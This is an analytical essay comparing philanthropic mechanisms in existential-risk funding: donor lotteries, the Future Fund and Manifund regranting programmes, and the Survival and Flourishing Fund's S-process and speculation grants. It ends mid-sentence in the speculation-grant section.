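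Telleen-Lawton tried to choose differently from the large funds. He would have spent a couple of hours picking among organisations he already knew if he had been giving $5,000, but with $46,000 he wanted projects that would do something different because of his money. That ruled out those that Open Philanthropy and similar funders were already covering. Epidemic Forecasting suited him because it was deciding how many forecasters and engineers to hire, and he thought the usual funders' fixed cycles might be too slow. The Czech group later won substantial money from the Centre for Effective Altruism and others, so the lottery grant to it looks more like early funding than support for something the large funders would have rejected.

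Rheingans-Yoo recommended that mid-sized donors look for one thing the consensus has missed instead of repeating the whole evaluation. He applied this to a charity that a leading animal-welfare evaluator had already given its top ranking five times in a row. He thought other donors overestimated how much moral appeals would change what people eat, and so undervalued an organisation that tries to make alternatives to animal products cheaper and tastier. This is a sensible way to use limited time, but a donor who follows it will often give to organisations that others already support.

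Three people are too few to generalise from, and together they directed only about 14 percent of the money that entrants have won. No one knows how their grants compare with what the other entrants would have chosen.

The lack of later accounts is unfortunate, but requiring winners to write them might not help. Some potential entrants reportedly stayed away because they didn't want to have to publish an article if they won. *Should donor lottery winners write reports?* tried to model whether reports are worthwhile and first concluded that they probably were, since they could improve other people's giving. An update made that conclusion much less certain, because readers may put too much trust in winners, who are chosen by chance rather than for their expertise. Having to justify a grant in public could also push winners towards safe choices.

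### Objections

The formula assumes that the last $1,000 of a $100,000 pot does as much good as the first. This is often false for a single small charity. A group with a budget of $50,000 would much prefer a certain $10,000 to a 10 percent chance of $100,000, because it may have to lay someone off in the nine years out of ten when it gets nothing. A winner can avoid part of the problem by splitting the pot between several organisations or spreading it over several years. But a donor who is one of a small group's main supporters does better to keep giving to it directly. Many existential-risk groups are in this position, so the lottery suits donors whose gifts would otherwise be a small part of a large budget.

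Entrants also worry about paying for other people's bad choices. Suppose ten people put in $10,000 each. You have a 90% chance of your $10,000 going to a charity someone else chose, an expected loss of $9,000, and a 10% chance of sending the other entrants' $90,000 to a charity you chose, an expected gain of $9,000. The expected loss and gain cancel out, even if the other nine would waste all the money.

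This reply fails if another entrant would do active harm and could do more with a large pot than with a small gift. That is a real concern in fields where research itself can be dangerous. Telleen-Lawton dealt with it by looking for projects with an obviously low risk of harm and leaving the rest to institutions with several reviewers. The charity holding the money can also refuse a recommendation, though its published rules mostly cover what it can legally fund.

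A subtler drawback is that people who lose the draw have no reason to think about charities that year. Under *Why you should give to a donor lottery this giving season*, one commenter argued that the community learns which organisations look promising from donors' ordinary deliberations, even when the money goes to well-known ones. Under *Announcing the 2017 donor lottery*, another asked whether giving directly to a charity might do more to persuade others to give. Kuhn and Baka advised people to keep making some of their donations directly so that they stay engaged. This seems adequate, since someone can get most of the practice of choosing charities by thinking hard about where to give a few hundred dollars.

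The most damaging criticism is that a lottery chooses its evaluator at random and starts again with a beginner every year, whereas EA Funds chooses its managers for their skill. AnonymousEAForumAccount (2025), who made this criticism in *Donor Lotteries Aren't Worth the Effort*, doubted that a random member of the movement could beat a fund manager after a week's work, but thought it more plausible after about 500 hours. At $50 an hour, that time is worth $25,000, so to break even the winner would have to do 25 percent better than the fund with a $100,000 pot, or 12.5 percent better with $200,000.

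A donor lottery can save effort even if the winner does no more research than usual. One commenter said that choosing where to give already takes him time and effort, and that he could follow the same plan with ten times the money. If he has a 10 percent chance of winning, he does the same expected good for a tenth of the expected effort. A winner who doubts their own judgement can give the whole pot to EA Funds.

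This reply holds for people who know their limits. AnonymousEAForumAccount responded that winners may overestimate themselves and that there is no evidence of any winner deferring to a fund. Rheingans-Yoo, the only winner known to have considered deferring, decided against it. A lottery saves almost no effort for someone who already gives to a managed fund without much thought.

Delay can also use up the gains. Telleen-Lawton took more than three years to give away his winnings, partly because he was no longer satisfied with the obvious choices. He estimated that he lost at least $5,000 by not investing the money properly in the meantime. That is 11 percent of the pot, or more than half of the 20 percent improvement in the worked example. Rheingans-Yoo was still finalising his first grants more than a year after the draw. A rule that sends unspent money to a fund after, say, 18 months would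 limit such delays, but it would also have prevented the grant to Epidemic Forecasting.

### Does it give small donors more power?

A donor who gives g dollars, including the benefactor, has a g/B chance of directing B dollars, so the expected amount they direct is still g. In the $2 million draw of January 2023, the entrants together had a 3.4 percent chance of taking control of $1,932,000 of the benefactor's money, and the benefactor had a 96.6 percent chance of taking control of the entrants' $68,000. Each side's expected gain from the other was about $65,700, so on average no money moves from the large donor to the small ones.

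Any single draw does move money. A commenter on the 2022 announcement argued that a winner would mostly be directing the benefactor's money, so entrants should ask whether they could spend it better than the benefactor would. Buonanno, who had won $500,000 in the previous season, replied that the benefactor gives up nothing in expectation. He was right about the amounts, but the critic still had a point, because a lottery does less good overall if the benefactor would have used the pot better than the entrants.

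The benefactor in 2019–20 was Shulman himself, using a discretionary fund at the Centre for Effective Altruism. Another commenter suggested that the money came from Open Philanthropy's $5 million grant in 2018 to create such a fund. If so, small donors who won the big pots in those years were partly directing the largest funder's money, with its permission. When the later benefactor withdrew, the largest pot fell from $2 million to $100,000.

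A donor lottery gives researchers whom the large funds have turned down another possible funder. The first 18 entrants gave about $2,500 each on average, too little for any of them to pay a salary, but the draw gave one of them control of enough money to do so. The winner is different each year, and grant-seekers have to find them. Neither of Telleen-Lawton's grantees knew that he had money to give until he or a friend approached them, and he thought this was probably his biggest mistake.

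The sums are also small. All winnings from 2018 to 2025 total less than 1 percent of what AI safety alone received in 2025. A much larger lottery would not change how much influence each funder has on average. If every AI safety funder had put its 2025 budget into a single draw, Coefficient Giving would have had about a 72 percent chance of deciding where all of it went.

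## Do independent regrantors find projects that central funders miss?

In regranting, unlike in a donor lottery, the donor chooses people for their judgement and gives them money to grant to others. Most regrantors have full-time jobs in the field and make grants on the side, often to people they have taught, worked with or read. Advocates expect them to find good projects that a foundation's staff would never hear about.

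But a foundation may also decline to fund a project it knows well. Its staff may think the grant is too small to bother with, worry about the foundation's reputation, or disagree that the work is valuable. A donor who only wants to hear about more projects can use regrantors to find them. Critics of existential-risk funding want people who will back work that the main funders have seen and turned down, and it is much harder to show that regrantors do this.

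### A hundred budgets at the Future Fund

The largest test of regranting took place in 2022 at the Future Fund, the part of FTX's foundation that supported work on humanity's long-term prospects. It began in February with 21 regrantors and had more than 100 by April. Each had a budget of $100,000 to a few million dollars to spend within about six months. Regrantors had to come up with their own ideas, deal with the grantees and answer for the quality of their work.

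Staff checked every recommendation for possible harm, conflicts of interest and effects on the effective-altruist community, and usually replied within 72 hours. They were less willing to approve grants to the movement's usual recipients because they wanted regrantors to bring in new projects. The fund paid regrantors according to the amount and quality of their grantmaking, and part of the pay depended on whether the fund later supported the projects they had started.

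The fund also ran an open call for applications, and its staff made other grants to projects they had come across themselves. Beckstead, leopold and colleagues (2022), in *Future Fund June 2022 Update*, reported on all three after about four months:

| | Regrantors | Open call | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grants and investments | 168 | 69 | 25 |
| Total | $31M | $27M | $73M |
| Average size | $185,000 | $390,000 | $2.9M |
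| To AI | $11M | $5M | $5M |
| To biological risks and recovery from catastrophe | $1M | $12M | $18M |
| To effective altruism itself | $7M | $3M | $24M |

Only 11 of the 168 regrants were for $500,000 or more, but they accounted for $23 million, about three-quarters of the money. One gave $5 million to Ought, which was building an AI research assistant. The 110 grants of less than $50,000 totaled $2 million. More than half of the hundred regrantors the fund had invited had not made a grant, while a few very active ones had spent their whole budgets and received more.

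Regrantors also put only about 3 percent of their money into biosecurity, compared with 44 percent for the open call. Through the open call, staff found work on protective equipment and on inactivating pathogens that they might not otherwise have considered. In this field, open applications turned up far more to fund than regrantors' contacts did. Few of the regrantors may have known much about biosecurity, but outsiders could not check because the fund did not publish their names.

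One of the best anecdotes in favour of regranting comes from biosecurity. A regrantor read a paper on the Biological Weapons Convention by Braden Leach, a law student at Berkeley, and offered to pay him to work on biosecurity policy. The fund approved the grant within 24 hours, in time for Leach to choose it over a pending offer from a law firm. He received $175,000 to work at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. A funder that waited for applications would probably have missed him.

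### Scouts or independent judges?

The staff liked regranting best of the models they had tried. They would not have known about most of the regrants by default, the grants seemed about as good as those from other sources, and each dollar took less than half as much staff time as in the open call. But Beckstead and colleagues reported that about 80 percent of the regranted money went to grants the staff would probably have been happy to make without deferring to the regrantor.

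The regrantors mostly found projects and suggested them to the fund's staff, who usually agreed. Only about $6 million went to grants for which the regrantor's judgement counted for more than the fund's.

The 80 percent is a share of dollars, so it mostly reflects the 11 largest grants. The other 157 grants totaled only about $9 million. If the staff would have chosen all the large grants themselves, the disputed $6 million would be two-thirds of the money in the smaller ones. Disagreement may have been common among small grants, but the update doesn't report how many were disputed.

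All these verdicts come from the people who designed the programme, when hardly any project had results. The staff said it was too early to tell whether the new projects would go well. The time saving may also be smaller than it looks. One commenter on the update asked whether the comparison counted regrantors' hours, and nobody from the fund answered. If it did not, some of the work had moved from the staff to the regrantors. But another commenter said that an open call probably takes much more of applicants' time than regranting does.

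The open call disappointed the staff, who had hoped to attract technology founders from outside the movement. Most of the applications that interested them came from people who already belonged to it or worked in the same areas. The three-week deadline may explain this better than the open-call format does. A commenter noted that three weeks is very little time for someone with a full-time job and no contacts in the field to work out a fundable idea.

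The call also took about twice as long to process as the staff had hoped, largely because they debated borderline cases. A fifth of the 1,700 applications got a score of 6 out of 10 or higher from their first reviewer, and the fund supported 18 percent of those. That is about 61 of the 69 grants, so first reviewers had already picked out nearly all the eventual winners, along with several hundred others. Drawing lots among the borderline cases might have reduced the debate.

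The new fund distributed more than half of its money, $73 million, through staff-led grants. The staff had expected other funders to pay for most of the best projects anyway, and their experience was consistent with this. This grantmaking was much like what already existed, since it continued the kind of work Beckstead had done at Open Philanthropy.

### What FTX's collapse cut short

The most valuable part of the programme was a little-discussed experiment in which the fund partly randomised who became a regrantor and who became a "grant recommender". It recruited more than 50 recommenders, who had no budget but could submit proposals on a short form, and staff gave their views some weight.

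Comparing recommenders with regrantors could have shown whether regrantors need budgets. If recommenders had brought in as many good projects, a foundation could collect tips from well-connected people and make the decisions itself. The fund discontinued a public form for suggesting grants after it produced less useful information than staff had hoped, which hints that tips are not enough. But anyone could fill in that form, whereas the fund had chosen the recommenders.

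Parker Whitfill, a commenter on the update, suggested another use for the randomisation. Economists often study courts that assign cases to judges at random, because any systematic difference in outcomes must come from the judges. The fund could likewise have studied what kinds of people make good grants, for example whether those who give larger sums get better results. It would have had to assess the projects a few years later, including some it had turned down.

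The Future Fund's staff planned a systematic review for October 2022. FTX collapsed in November, the entire team resigned, and neither the fund nor its former staff seem to have published an evaluation. The total that regrantors gave away is also unclear. When Manifund launched its own regranting programme in 2023, it said the Future Fund had distributed about $100 million through regrantors, but that is the amount the fund had set aside. By mid-June 2022, regrantors had given away less than a third of it.

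Fortune (2022) reported that the fund's departing advisers believed it would be unable to honour many of its grants. Our World in Data, a research group that publishes statistics on global problems, avoided the problem because its board had made its own checks and rejected the fund's offer. The Deep Dive's *Future Fund Beneficiaries Still Scrambling Months After FTX Collapse* described some grantees who had received nothing and others who had the money but feared having to return it.

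More than 100 regrantors lost their budgets at once because all the money came from one fortune. Grantees who thought they had found an alternative to Open Philanthropy, the field's largest funder, then applied to it. Open Philanthropy recommended $753,162 to help individual Future Fund grantees change their career plans, and supported affected organisations separately.

### Manifund's smaller, public version

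Manifund began regranting in 2023 with 14 regrantors, who had budgets of $50,000 to $400,000. It shares a founder, Austin Chen, with the prediction-market company Manifold, which had received $1 million from one of the Future Fund's regrantors. By July 2026, according to Manifund's *Where regrantors give*, 22 regrantors had made 331 grants totaling $5.1 million. The average grant was about $15,000, less than a tenth of the Future Fund's average.

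Unlike the Future Fund, Manifund publishes nearly everything, including each regrantor's name and usually a comment on why they chose the project. Its staff check that a grant is legal, legitimate and in line with Manifund's mission.

Publishing the reasons for a grant helps other funders notice the project. In 2024 two regrantors gave Gavin Leech $9,000 to update his guide to research on AI safety. Someone at Open Philanthropy then saw the proposal in a forum post by Manifund and added $5,000, according to Richardson's *What makes a good "regrant"?* This is a clear but very small example of regrantors finding a project that a central funder had missed, and one of the two regrantors was less sure than Richardson that it had been a good grant.

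Manifund's openness makes it less suitable for work that requires secrecy. At the launch, it told people with sensitive proposals to apply elsewhere, which would rule out some work on biological or nuclear weapons. The first round welcomed proposals on biological risk, but the programme now concentrates on AI safety. Judging by titles, the 2025 grant closest to biosecurity was for a project on isolating knowledge of chemical, biological and nuclear weapons in language models.

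The 2025 cycle ran from the second quarter of that year to the second quarter of 2026. Regrantors made 146 grants worth $2.0 million, nearly all of their $2.1 million budget. Roughly three-quarters of the grants were for $10,000 or less and paid for things like travel to a conference, a few months of software development, or an AI safety musical. But eight projects took more than half of the money:

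| Project | From regrantors | Regrantors |
|---|---|---|
| Forethought, research on the transition to superintelligent AI | $365,000 | 5 |
| Lyptus Research, a new AI safety group in Sydney | $150,000 | 1 |
| Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the forum LessWrong | $135,000 | 4 |
| Apart Research, which trains AI safety researchers | $115,000 | 4 |
| A feature film about humans gradually losing power to AI | $100,000 | 2 |
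| AI Digest, interactive explanations of AI | $97,000 | 4 |
| Research on how AI systems might bargain without contact | $80,000 | 3 |
| A blogging fellowship at the magazine *Asterisk* | $70,000 | 2 |

Some of these grants fit the theory that regrantors find projects central funders miss. The Sydney group was new and far from the main funders, and a foundation committee might well have hesitated over the film. But Forethought, Lightcone, Apart and AI Digest were already well known in AI safety, and they received $712,000, more than a third of the total. Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gave about $450,000, including $200,000 to Forethought, which he had asked to apply. All five regrantors who supported Forethought did so in the same month.

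Regrantors can be useful even when they fund a well-known group. Several wrote that Lightcone struggles to get money from the usual sources. If they are right, central funders know about Lightcone but have decided not to fund it, or not to give it more, and regrantors offer an alternative. But one of them, Marius Hobbhahn, admitted that he had meant to support individuals who study whether AI systems scheme against their users, and ended up giving Lightcone about half of his remaining money.

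In *Some fun lessons I learned as a junior regrantor*, Becker writes that he expected to find projects through his unusually wide professional network. Of the eight grants he made in Manifund's first round, only one came from asking that network for ideas, and only one more from private knowledge. He suspected that his $50,000 budget was too small for the kind of opportunity people recommend, such as hiring a talented person to start an organisation. He also had few face-to-face conversations that year.

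Becker still thought he had been useful. Three of the people he funded would not have asked anyone for money without him, and Open Philanthropy had more or less turned down two other projects he supported. He also gave $2,500 to Holly Elmore, who was organising for a moratorium on advanced AI and whom most philanthropists found hard to support. These small grants are better evidence of independence than any of the large grants Manifund lists.

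Funding projects that others have rejected is risky, because when experienced funders have examined a project and declined it, their refusal is some evidence that it is weak. Nanda explained that he was happy to fund the *Asterisk* fellowship because other funders had overlooked it rather than rejected it, so there was no adverse selection. Regrantors who back rejected projects will fund a few good ones and many that deserved rejection. Because a single enthusiastic regrantor is enough to get a dangerous project funded, both programmes also kept a central check for harm.

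### The 53-fold return

Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026) makes the boldest claim for regranting. In August 2023, four regrantors gave $143,200 to what became Timaeus, its first research funding. Timaeus studies how structure develops inside a neural network during training. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave it $455,000 a few months later, and Coefficient Giving made grants of $2 million and $1.5 million in 2025. In June 2026, Timaeus announced that it was merging into Resolution, a new AI safety organisation that then received $160 million from Coefficient Giving.

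Manifund asks what the first regrant would be worth if Timaeus had been a startup. It credits Timaeus with 20 percent of Resolution's grant and compares that with everything Timaeus raised in 2023:

return = (0.20 × $160,000,000) / $599,700 ≈ 53

Multiplying the $143,200 by 53 gives $7.6 million, so by this estimate one grant was worth more than the $5.2 million that Manifund had budgeted for regranting since it began.

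Manifund's 20 percent is a guess, but a cautious one, since about half of Resolution's founding team came from Timaeus. The $160 million is a bigger problem because only $108 million of it is certain, according to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*. The other $52 million depends on how hiring goes and how much computing power Resolution needs. With only the $108 million, the return falls to 36-fold and the regrant is worth about $5.2 million, almost exactly the whole budget.

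The comparison with a startup also leaves out dilution. When a company sells new shares, its early investors own a smaller fraction of it. Manifund assumes that Timaeus "sold" the same fraction of its impact each year. If that fraction was 20 percent, investors from 2023 would have kept 51 percent of their original stake (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8) after the rounds of 2024, 2025 and 2026.

| Assumptions | Return | Value of the $143,200 |
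|---|---|---|
| Manifund's calculation | 53-fold | $7.6M |
| Certain money only | 36-fold | $5.2M |
| Certain money only, with dilution of 20% a year | 18-fold | $2.6M |

Even an 18-fold return, which would delight an investor, means less for grants, because a grant is money that someone is about to spend, while a company's value reflects what investors expect it to earn. If Resolution spent all $160 million and discovered nothing, Manifund's formula would still give a 53-fold return.

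The formula also doesn't show how much difference the regrantors made. Richardson, who works for Manifund, thought that Timaeus would probably have got its later funding anyway, and that the regrant brought its work forward by some months. Jesse Hoogland, who led Timaeus, agrees that the work started months sooner, but is "pretty sure" that the regrantors' public support also helped persuade the Survival and Flourishing Fund to fund it. An earlier start has some value, perhaps a lot if advanced AI is close, but much less than a share of everything that Timaeus and its successor will ever do.

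By the same calculation, every other 2023 funder of Timaeus would also have had a 53-fold return. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which has no individual regrantors, would have turned its $455,000 into $24 million, three times as much as the regrantors. The calculation is at most an argument for funding Timaeus early, not for doing so through regrantors.

Resolution is also an unusual case. Pirate Wires' *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (2026) quotes Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, calling the grant "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet". Somebody will always have been the first to fund the recipient of a field's largest grant, so being first doesn't by itself show unusual foresight. Testing whether regrantors have such foresight would require following all the new groups they backed in 2023, along with the groups that other funders backed that year.

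### Judging grants by later grants

Manifund argues that a few successes can prove the programme's value, because a small share of grants produces most of the benefit. This is sound in principle, but only if the estimates of those successes' impact are right. Picking a grant from hundreds because it looks spectacular makes an overestimate more likely.

Manifund found its other highlights through a similar search, asking an AI system to rank its past regrants and presenting six of the top eight, counting two related grants as one. Together they total about $740,000, or 15 percent of the money regrantors have given. The largest, $335,000 to the AI safety group Apollo Research, came after Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund had provided $2 million, and Manifund admits that this makes the grant less exciting.

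Most of these stories include later funding. Robert Long got $7,200 for five weeks of research on AI consciousness and later founded Eleos AI, which has raised over $2 million. The newsletter ChinaTalk grew from a part-time operation to a staff of five, with help from Coefficient Giving and others. If later funding is the measure of success, a project that the big funders never take up counts as a failure regardless of what it achieves.

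That makes later funding a particularly bad test of whether regrantors are independent. A project counts as a success only if Coefficient Giving or a similar funder later comes to like it, so the test can show that regrantors funded projects before Coefficient Giving did, but not that they found any it would have continued to miss. Regrantors who want a good record on this measure have a reason to predict what the large funders will want in two years' time.

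The Future Fund had built this incentive into how it paid regrantors. Manifund wants people with good early picks to control more money, and *What we're funding (weeks 2-4)* reports that Manifund raised two regrantors' budgets by $50,000 each within the first month of the programme. Manifund must have based this on how promising the grants looked, since none of the projects had had time to produce much.

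Readers of the Manifund post suggested letting early donors recover their money when a larger funder later supports the same project, much as the Survival and Flourishing Fund does with its speculation grants. This would reward early donors for moving quickly on projects that are likely to get support anyway, but it wouldn't help work that large funders dislike, because no later grant would repay the early donors.

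Manifund has better evidence for some results. Google DeepMind and Anthropic now use Neuronpedia, an interpretability platform that got its first $2,500 from regrantors. A $190,000 regrant paid for a set of 3,600 questions that became the standard test of whether researchers have removed hazardous knowledge from a language model. People who did not fund these projects find them useful, which is more independent evidence of their value than another grant would be. However, these are Manifund's own descriptions, and it is unclear whether the same tools would have appeared without it.

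*A Donor's Biggest Decision*, an essay that uses "regrantor" for funds as well as individuals, sensibly advises donors to ask which grants a regrantor rejected, which ones failed, and what they learned. Manifund's public records make failures easier to check than at most funders, but few people have checked. Ryan Kidd, one of Manifund's most active regrantors, wrote on the site that he knew of very little public analysis of what AI safety organisations achieve.

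### Grants that fitted badly

To its credit, Manifund has published criticism of its own programme. Richardson picked three favourite regrants and three that seemed a poor fit. The favourites were Timaeus, ChinaTalk and Leech's research guide, and they cost $189,000 in total. The poor fits cost $550,000:

- Leopold Aschenbrenner gave $200,000 to Epoch AI, a research institute that already had money from Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, for a test of AI systems. The details were confidential, so no other funder could learn from the grant. Richardson also feared that tests of this kind help companies make AI more capable.
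- Dan Hendrycks gave $250,000 to a magazine project at the Center for AI Safety, which he runs himself.
- Adam Gleave gave $100,000 to SaferAI, a French organisation that Richardson thought might be growing faster than its leaders could manage.

Richardson expresses low confidence in these conclusions. Hendrycks disputed the choice of his magazine, which had been out for only a couple of weeks. Chen added that the recipients do good work, but he doubts whether regranting was the right way to pay for it. He wants regrants to resemble early investments in undervalued people, and these looked more like top-ups for established organisations.

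Still, the three grants make up more than a sixth of the money that regrantors had given before the 2025 cycle. Hendrycks's $250,000 grant to the Center for AI Safety, which he runs, shows most clearly how discretion can fail. Donors who trust him to run an organisation can give to it directly, and the grant did not help those who wanted him to find other people's projects.

Richardson seems too hard on SaferAI. Gleave defended the grant partly by arguing that SaferAI can't take Open Philanthropy's money, which leaves it with few other sources. An independent regrantor matters most to an organisation in that position, whatever its managers' experience. The case also shows that judging grants by whether they fund small, new and fast-growing projects can undervalue independence, even though Manifund names decentralisation as one of its aims.

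Chen noticed another weakness when he looked back at Timaeus and Apollo. The regrantors all thought these groups were obviously good, but each hoped another regrantor would fund them so they could save their own budget. Manifund calls this "funder chicken" when foundations do it, and dividing one pot among a dozen people can cause the same problem within the programme.

### Who gets a budget, and who pays?

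Manifund's first round relied on $1.5 million from an anonymous donor and smaller sums from effective-altruist funders. It raised $2.25 million for 2025. Regrantors don't have to find a donor for each project, but Manifund has to raise the money for their budgets, and its donors can decide which regrantors get one.

Manifund's first choices of regrantors caused an argument. Chen and Rachel Weinberg, a Manifund employee who had recently married him, each controlled $50,000. An anonymous commenter on the launch announcement asked whether Weinberg had any qualification apart from the relationship. Chen replied for Manifund that he had consulted advisers before hiring her, that the two of them needed budgets to test their own website, and that people should judge her by her grants. One of those grants went to Timaeus, so she did very well on the measure Manifund favours most.

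However, she did not discover Timaeus. Manifund says that she and Kidd added money because Evan Hubinger had funded and endorsed it. Hubinger, who works at Anthropic, had mentored Hoogland in the MATS training programme, which Kidd helped run. Four regrantors supported the project, but at least two of them were relying on a third. The number of regrantors behind a grant can therefore overstate how many people judged it independently.

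Most of Manifund's regrantors come from the same small professional world. The first ten announced for 2025 included people at Google DeepMind, METR and Apollo, and a grantmaker from Longview. Three of the ten do not appear among that cycle's grants, so here too some budgets had little effect. Manifund would like each regrantor to spend at least five hours a month regranting, which is a lot to ask of people who lead research teams.

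For 2026, Manifund listed 34 people it would be excited to have as regrantors, including past regrantors, staff of AI companies, and founders whom regrantors had once funded. The section for people with unusual networks, who could reach other countries, fields or age groups, lists only one person, a college student on leave to work at an AI safety organisation. Manifund acknowledged that the list needed more such people. It also invited staff from Coefficient Giving, Longview and Macroscopic, although it had mostly avoided existing grantmakers the year before.

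There is a reasonable case for inviting professional grantmakers to be regrantors. They come across projects that are too small or strange for their employers, and a separate budget would let them act on their own opinion. But they bring the central funders' knowledge and contacts, so a programme meant to reach people those funders don't know should probably look for regrantors elsewhere first.

Manifund's plans are larger than before. With $2 million, it would give 10 to 15 regrantors $100,000 each and top up those who do well. With $5 million, it would give 15 proven regrantors $200,000 each and 20 others $50,000 each. Its main argument for expanding is that many people's first $100,000 of grants will be better than a professional's last $100,000. Becker's experience supports this, since he expects any one regrantor to run out of good ideas fairly quickly. If he is right, giving a newcomer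 a small budget may be a better use of money than topping up a regrantor who did well the year before.

Manifund also offers to handle the paperwork for people who regrant their own money, starting at $50,000. It hopes employees of AI companies will sign up. It tried the idea with the researcher Leo Gao, who wanted to fund ambitious projects that others might hesitate to support. By the time Manifund reported on his programme, he had made ten grants of $10,000 each.

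These people are donors with good administrative support, but they are more independent than ordinary regrantors. If 20 of them each give their own money, an applicant has 20 separate chances, and no single donor can end the programme by withdrawing. Coefficient Giving's grant to Resolution includes a small regranting budget, but anyone who receives some of it still depends on Coefficient Giving. Employees who give away their own earnings avoid that dependence, but much of their wealth may be in AI company shares. They may therefore be no more willing than a foundation to fund campaigns to stop those companies.

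## How can several recommenders divide one pot without a vote?

Manifund's regrantors have separate budgets, so they can end up waiting for each other to pay. The Survival and Flourishing Fund instead keeps Jaan Tallinn's money in one pot. Its advisers, called recommenders, state how much good each additional dollar to each applicant would do. Software then simulates what the recommenders would fund if they took turns spending.

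The Survival and Flourishing Fund calls this the S-process, where the S stands for "simulation". Tallinn developed it with Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, and Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure.

### From opinions to grants

Details change from round to round. Under the recent rules, a round takes six to eight months and goes roughly like this:

1. An applicant first needs a speculation grant, a fast award from one person with a small budget. This guarantees that the application is eligible.
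2. Recommenders skim every eligible application and study some closely. For each one they enter a curve showing how the value of another dollar falls as the applicant gets more money.
3. They discuss their disagreements and can revise their curves until the end of the last meeting.
4. The funder enters similar curves for the recommenders, which show how much he values letting each of them direct more money.
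5. The software hands out the pot in small steps ($1,000 in 2021). Each step goes to the recommender whom the funder currently rates highest, and then to the applicant whom that recommender currently rates highest.
6. The funder can adjust the results before deciding what to give.

Suppose two recommenders, Ruth and Sam, have $20,000 each and spend it in steps of $10,000. They value the steps as follows, and think anything beyond the second step is worthless:

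| | First $10,000 | Second $10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth: project X | 10 | 4 |
| Ruth: project Y | 6 | 3 |
| Sam: project Y | 9 | 5 |
| Sam: project Z | 7 | 2 |

Ruth goes first and funds X (10), then Sam funds Y (9). Since Y now has its first $10,000, Ruth compares a second step for X (4) with a second step for Y (3) and chooses X. Sam then chooses a first step for Z (7) over a second for Y (5). X ends up with $20,000, and Y and Z with $10,000 each.

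X got everything it could use even though Sam saw no value in it. If the software had averaged their numbers, counting a missing entry as zero, Y would have received $20,000 and X only $10,000. Averaging also makes the result depend on how people use the scale. Ruth could outweigh Sam by multiplying all her numbers by 100, whereas in turn-taking this would change nothing.

So far Ruth and Sam have had equal budgets, but under the actual rule the funder's curves decide whose turn it is. Suppose he values successive steps through Ruth at 10, 8 and 6, and through Sam at 9 and 5. Ruth then gets three of the four turns and spends the last one on Y. X and Y receive $20,000 each and Z gets nothing, even if the funder has never read Z's application.

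### One enthusiast is enough

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) says the S-Process generally favours projects that at least one recommender is excited about over those that everyone likes. The clearest case in 2025 was Ovelle Bio, a biotechnology company that received a $667,000 recommendation even though at least two of the 12 recommenders publicly disendorsed the grant.

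This is good for hits-based giving, because a committee can't vote down an odd project that one member understands better than the others. It also risks the unilateralist's curse, in which a harmful action becomes more likely because any one of many people can take it alone. In 2021 recommenders couldn't enter a value below zero, so they could rate a dangerous project no lower than a useless one. If Sam thought X would do terrible damage, X would still get its $20,000 unless he persuaded Ruth to change her mind.

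Recommenders sometimes talked each other out of grants. In the second round of 2021, several organisations that recommenders had first wanted to fund received nothing after others argued that they were harmful. One recommender from that round still wanted the software to accept negative numbers and show them to everyone. This seems sensible, especially for biosecurity, but it would need a rule for how much one person's alarm should count, or a single recommender could veto a grant.

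Recommenders in 2021 at first had a weaker power, which let any one of them keep a grant off the public list but not stop the applicant from getting the money. They unanimously gave this up, partly because staying silent about a grant would have looked like endorsing it. The public disendorsements in 2025 solve that problem more openly.

Turn-taking can also neglect a project that everyone likes but nobody ranks first. The fund now partly corrects for this with a "Synthetic Mean Recommender", a simulated extra recommender that uses the average of everyone's curves, weighted to give each person equal influence. It accounted for $3.58 million in 2025, about a tenth of the total. FAR AI, an AI safety research group, got $676,000 of its $919,000 this way.

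### Ways to game it

Sam can do better by understating how much he likes Y. If he rates its first step at 6.5 instead of 9, his first choice becomes Z. Ruth then spends her second turn on Y, which leaves Sam free to give Y another $10,000. Measured by his true values, Sam's total rises from 16 to 21, while Ruth's falls from 20 to 19. So putting the money in one pot doesn't get rid of the "funder chicken" that troubled Manifund's regrantors. A shared pot may even make the game easier to play, because recommenders can see the likely result while they are still revising their curves.

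The recommender who wanted negative numbers thought everyone in 2021 had mostly resisted this temptation. They cared about the process, and they wanted to be invited back. Tallinn could also give less money to someone who behaved badly. This protection probably works well in a small group whose members trust each other, but it depends on the donor's power over the recommenders.

Applicants had an incentive to ask for too much. In 2021 recommenders described each curve with the value of the first dollar, the amount beyond which more money would be useless, and how much the line between them bent. With a straight line,

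grant = D × (1 − t/v)

where D is the amount beyond which money is useless, v is the value of the first dollar and t is the value at which the pot runs out. If t is half of v, a group that can use $200,000 gets $100,000. If it persuades a recommender that it could use $400,000, it gets $200,000. Recommenders could bend the curve to prevent this, but the effect still favoured applicants with ambitious budgets. The organisers planned to let recommenders enter any declining curve.

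Lack of time was a bigger problem. Recommenders in 2021 had other jobs, and they recommended some six- and seven-figure grants after very little investigation. They relied on what they already knew about people and organisations, which helped applicants with the right connections. Most of the money went to groups that openly identified with effective altruism, although the fund isn't formally part of the movement, so the critics' complaint about a shared outlook applies here too. Hiring staff to investigate applicants beforehand, as the same recommender suggested, would probably help newcomers more than any change to the formula.

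### The first yes

In 2022 the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave about 20 volunteers a combined $4 million to award as fast grants, according to its *Ongoing Speculation Grant Announcement*. One of them, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, wrote in *Win a Scott Aaronson Speculation Grant!* (2022) that Tallinn had invited him and that he had $200,000 to distribute. By February 2025 about 40 of these "speculators" had roughly $20 million between them, all from Tallinn.

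A speculator can approve a grant as little as a week after the request. If the recommendation for that organisation in the next round is higher, the fund pays the difference, and if it is lower, the organisation keeps what it has already received. ALLFED, which plans how to feed people after a nuclear war, had received $40,000 from speculators when the 2025 recommendation came in at $30,000, so it kept the full $40,000.

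A speculator's future budget depends on what that round thinks of the grant. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF's Speculation Grants Program* (2025) explains the calculation with an invented speculator, Alice, who spends $50,000 of her $200,000 on the "Beta Institute". Recommenders later value each dollar of the grant relative to the best dollar in the whole round. If they think her $50,000 did as much good as 33,000 of those best dollars, and Tallinn sets a multiplier of 3, then

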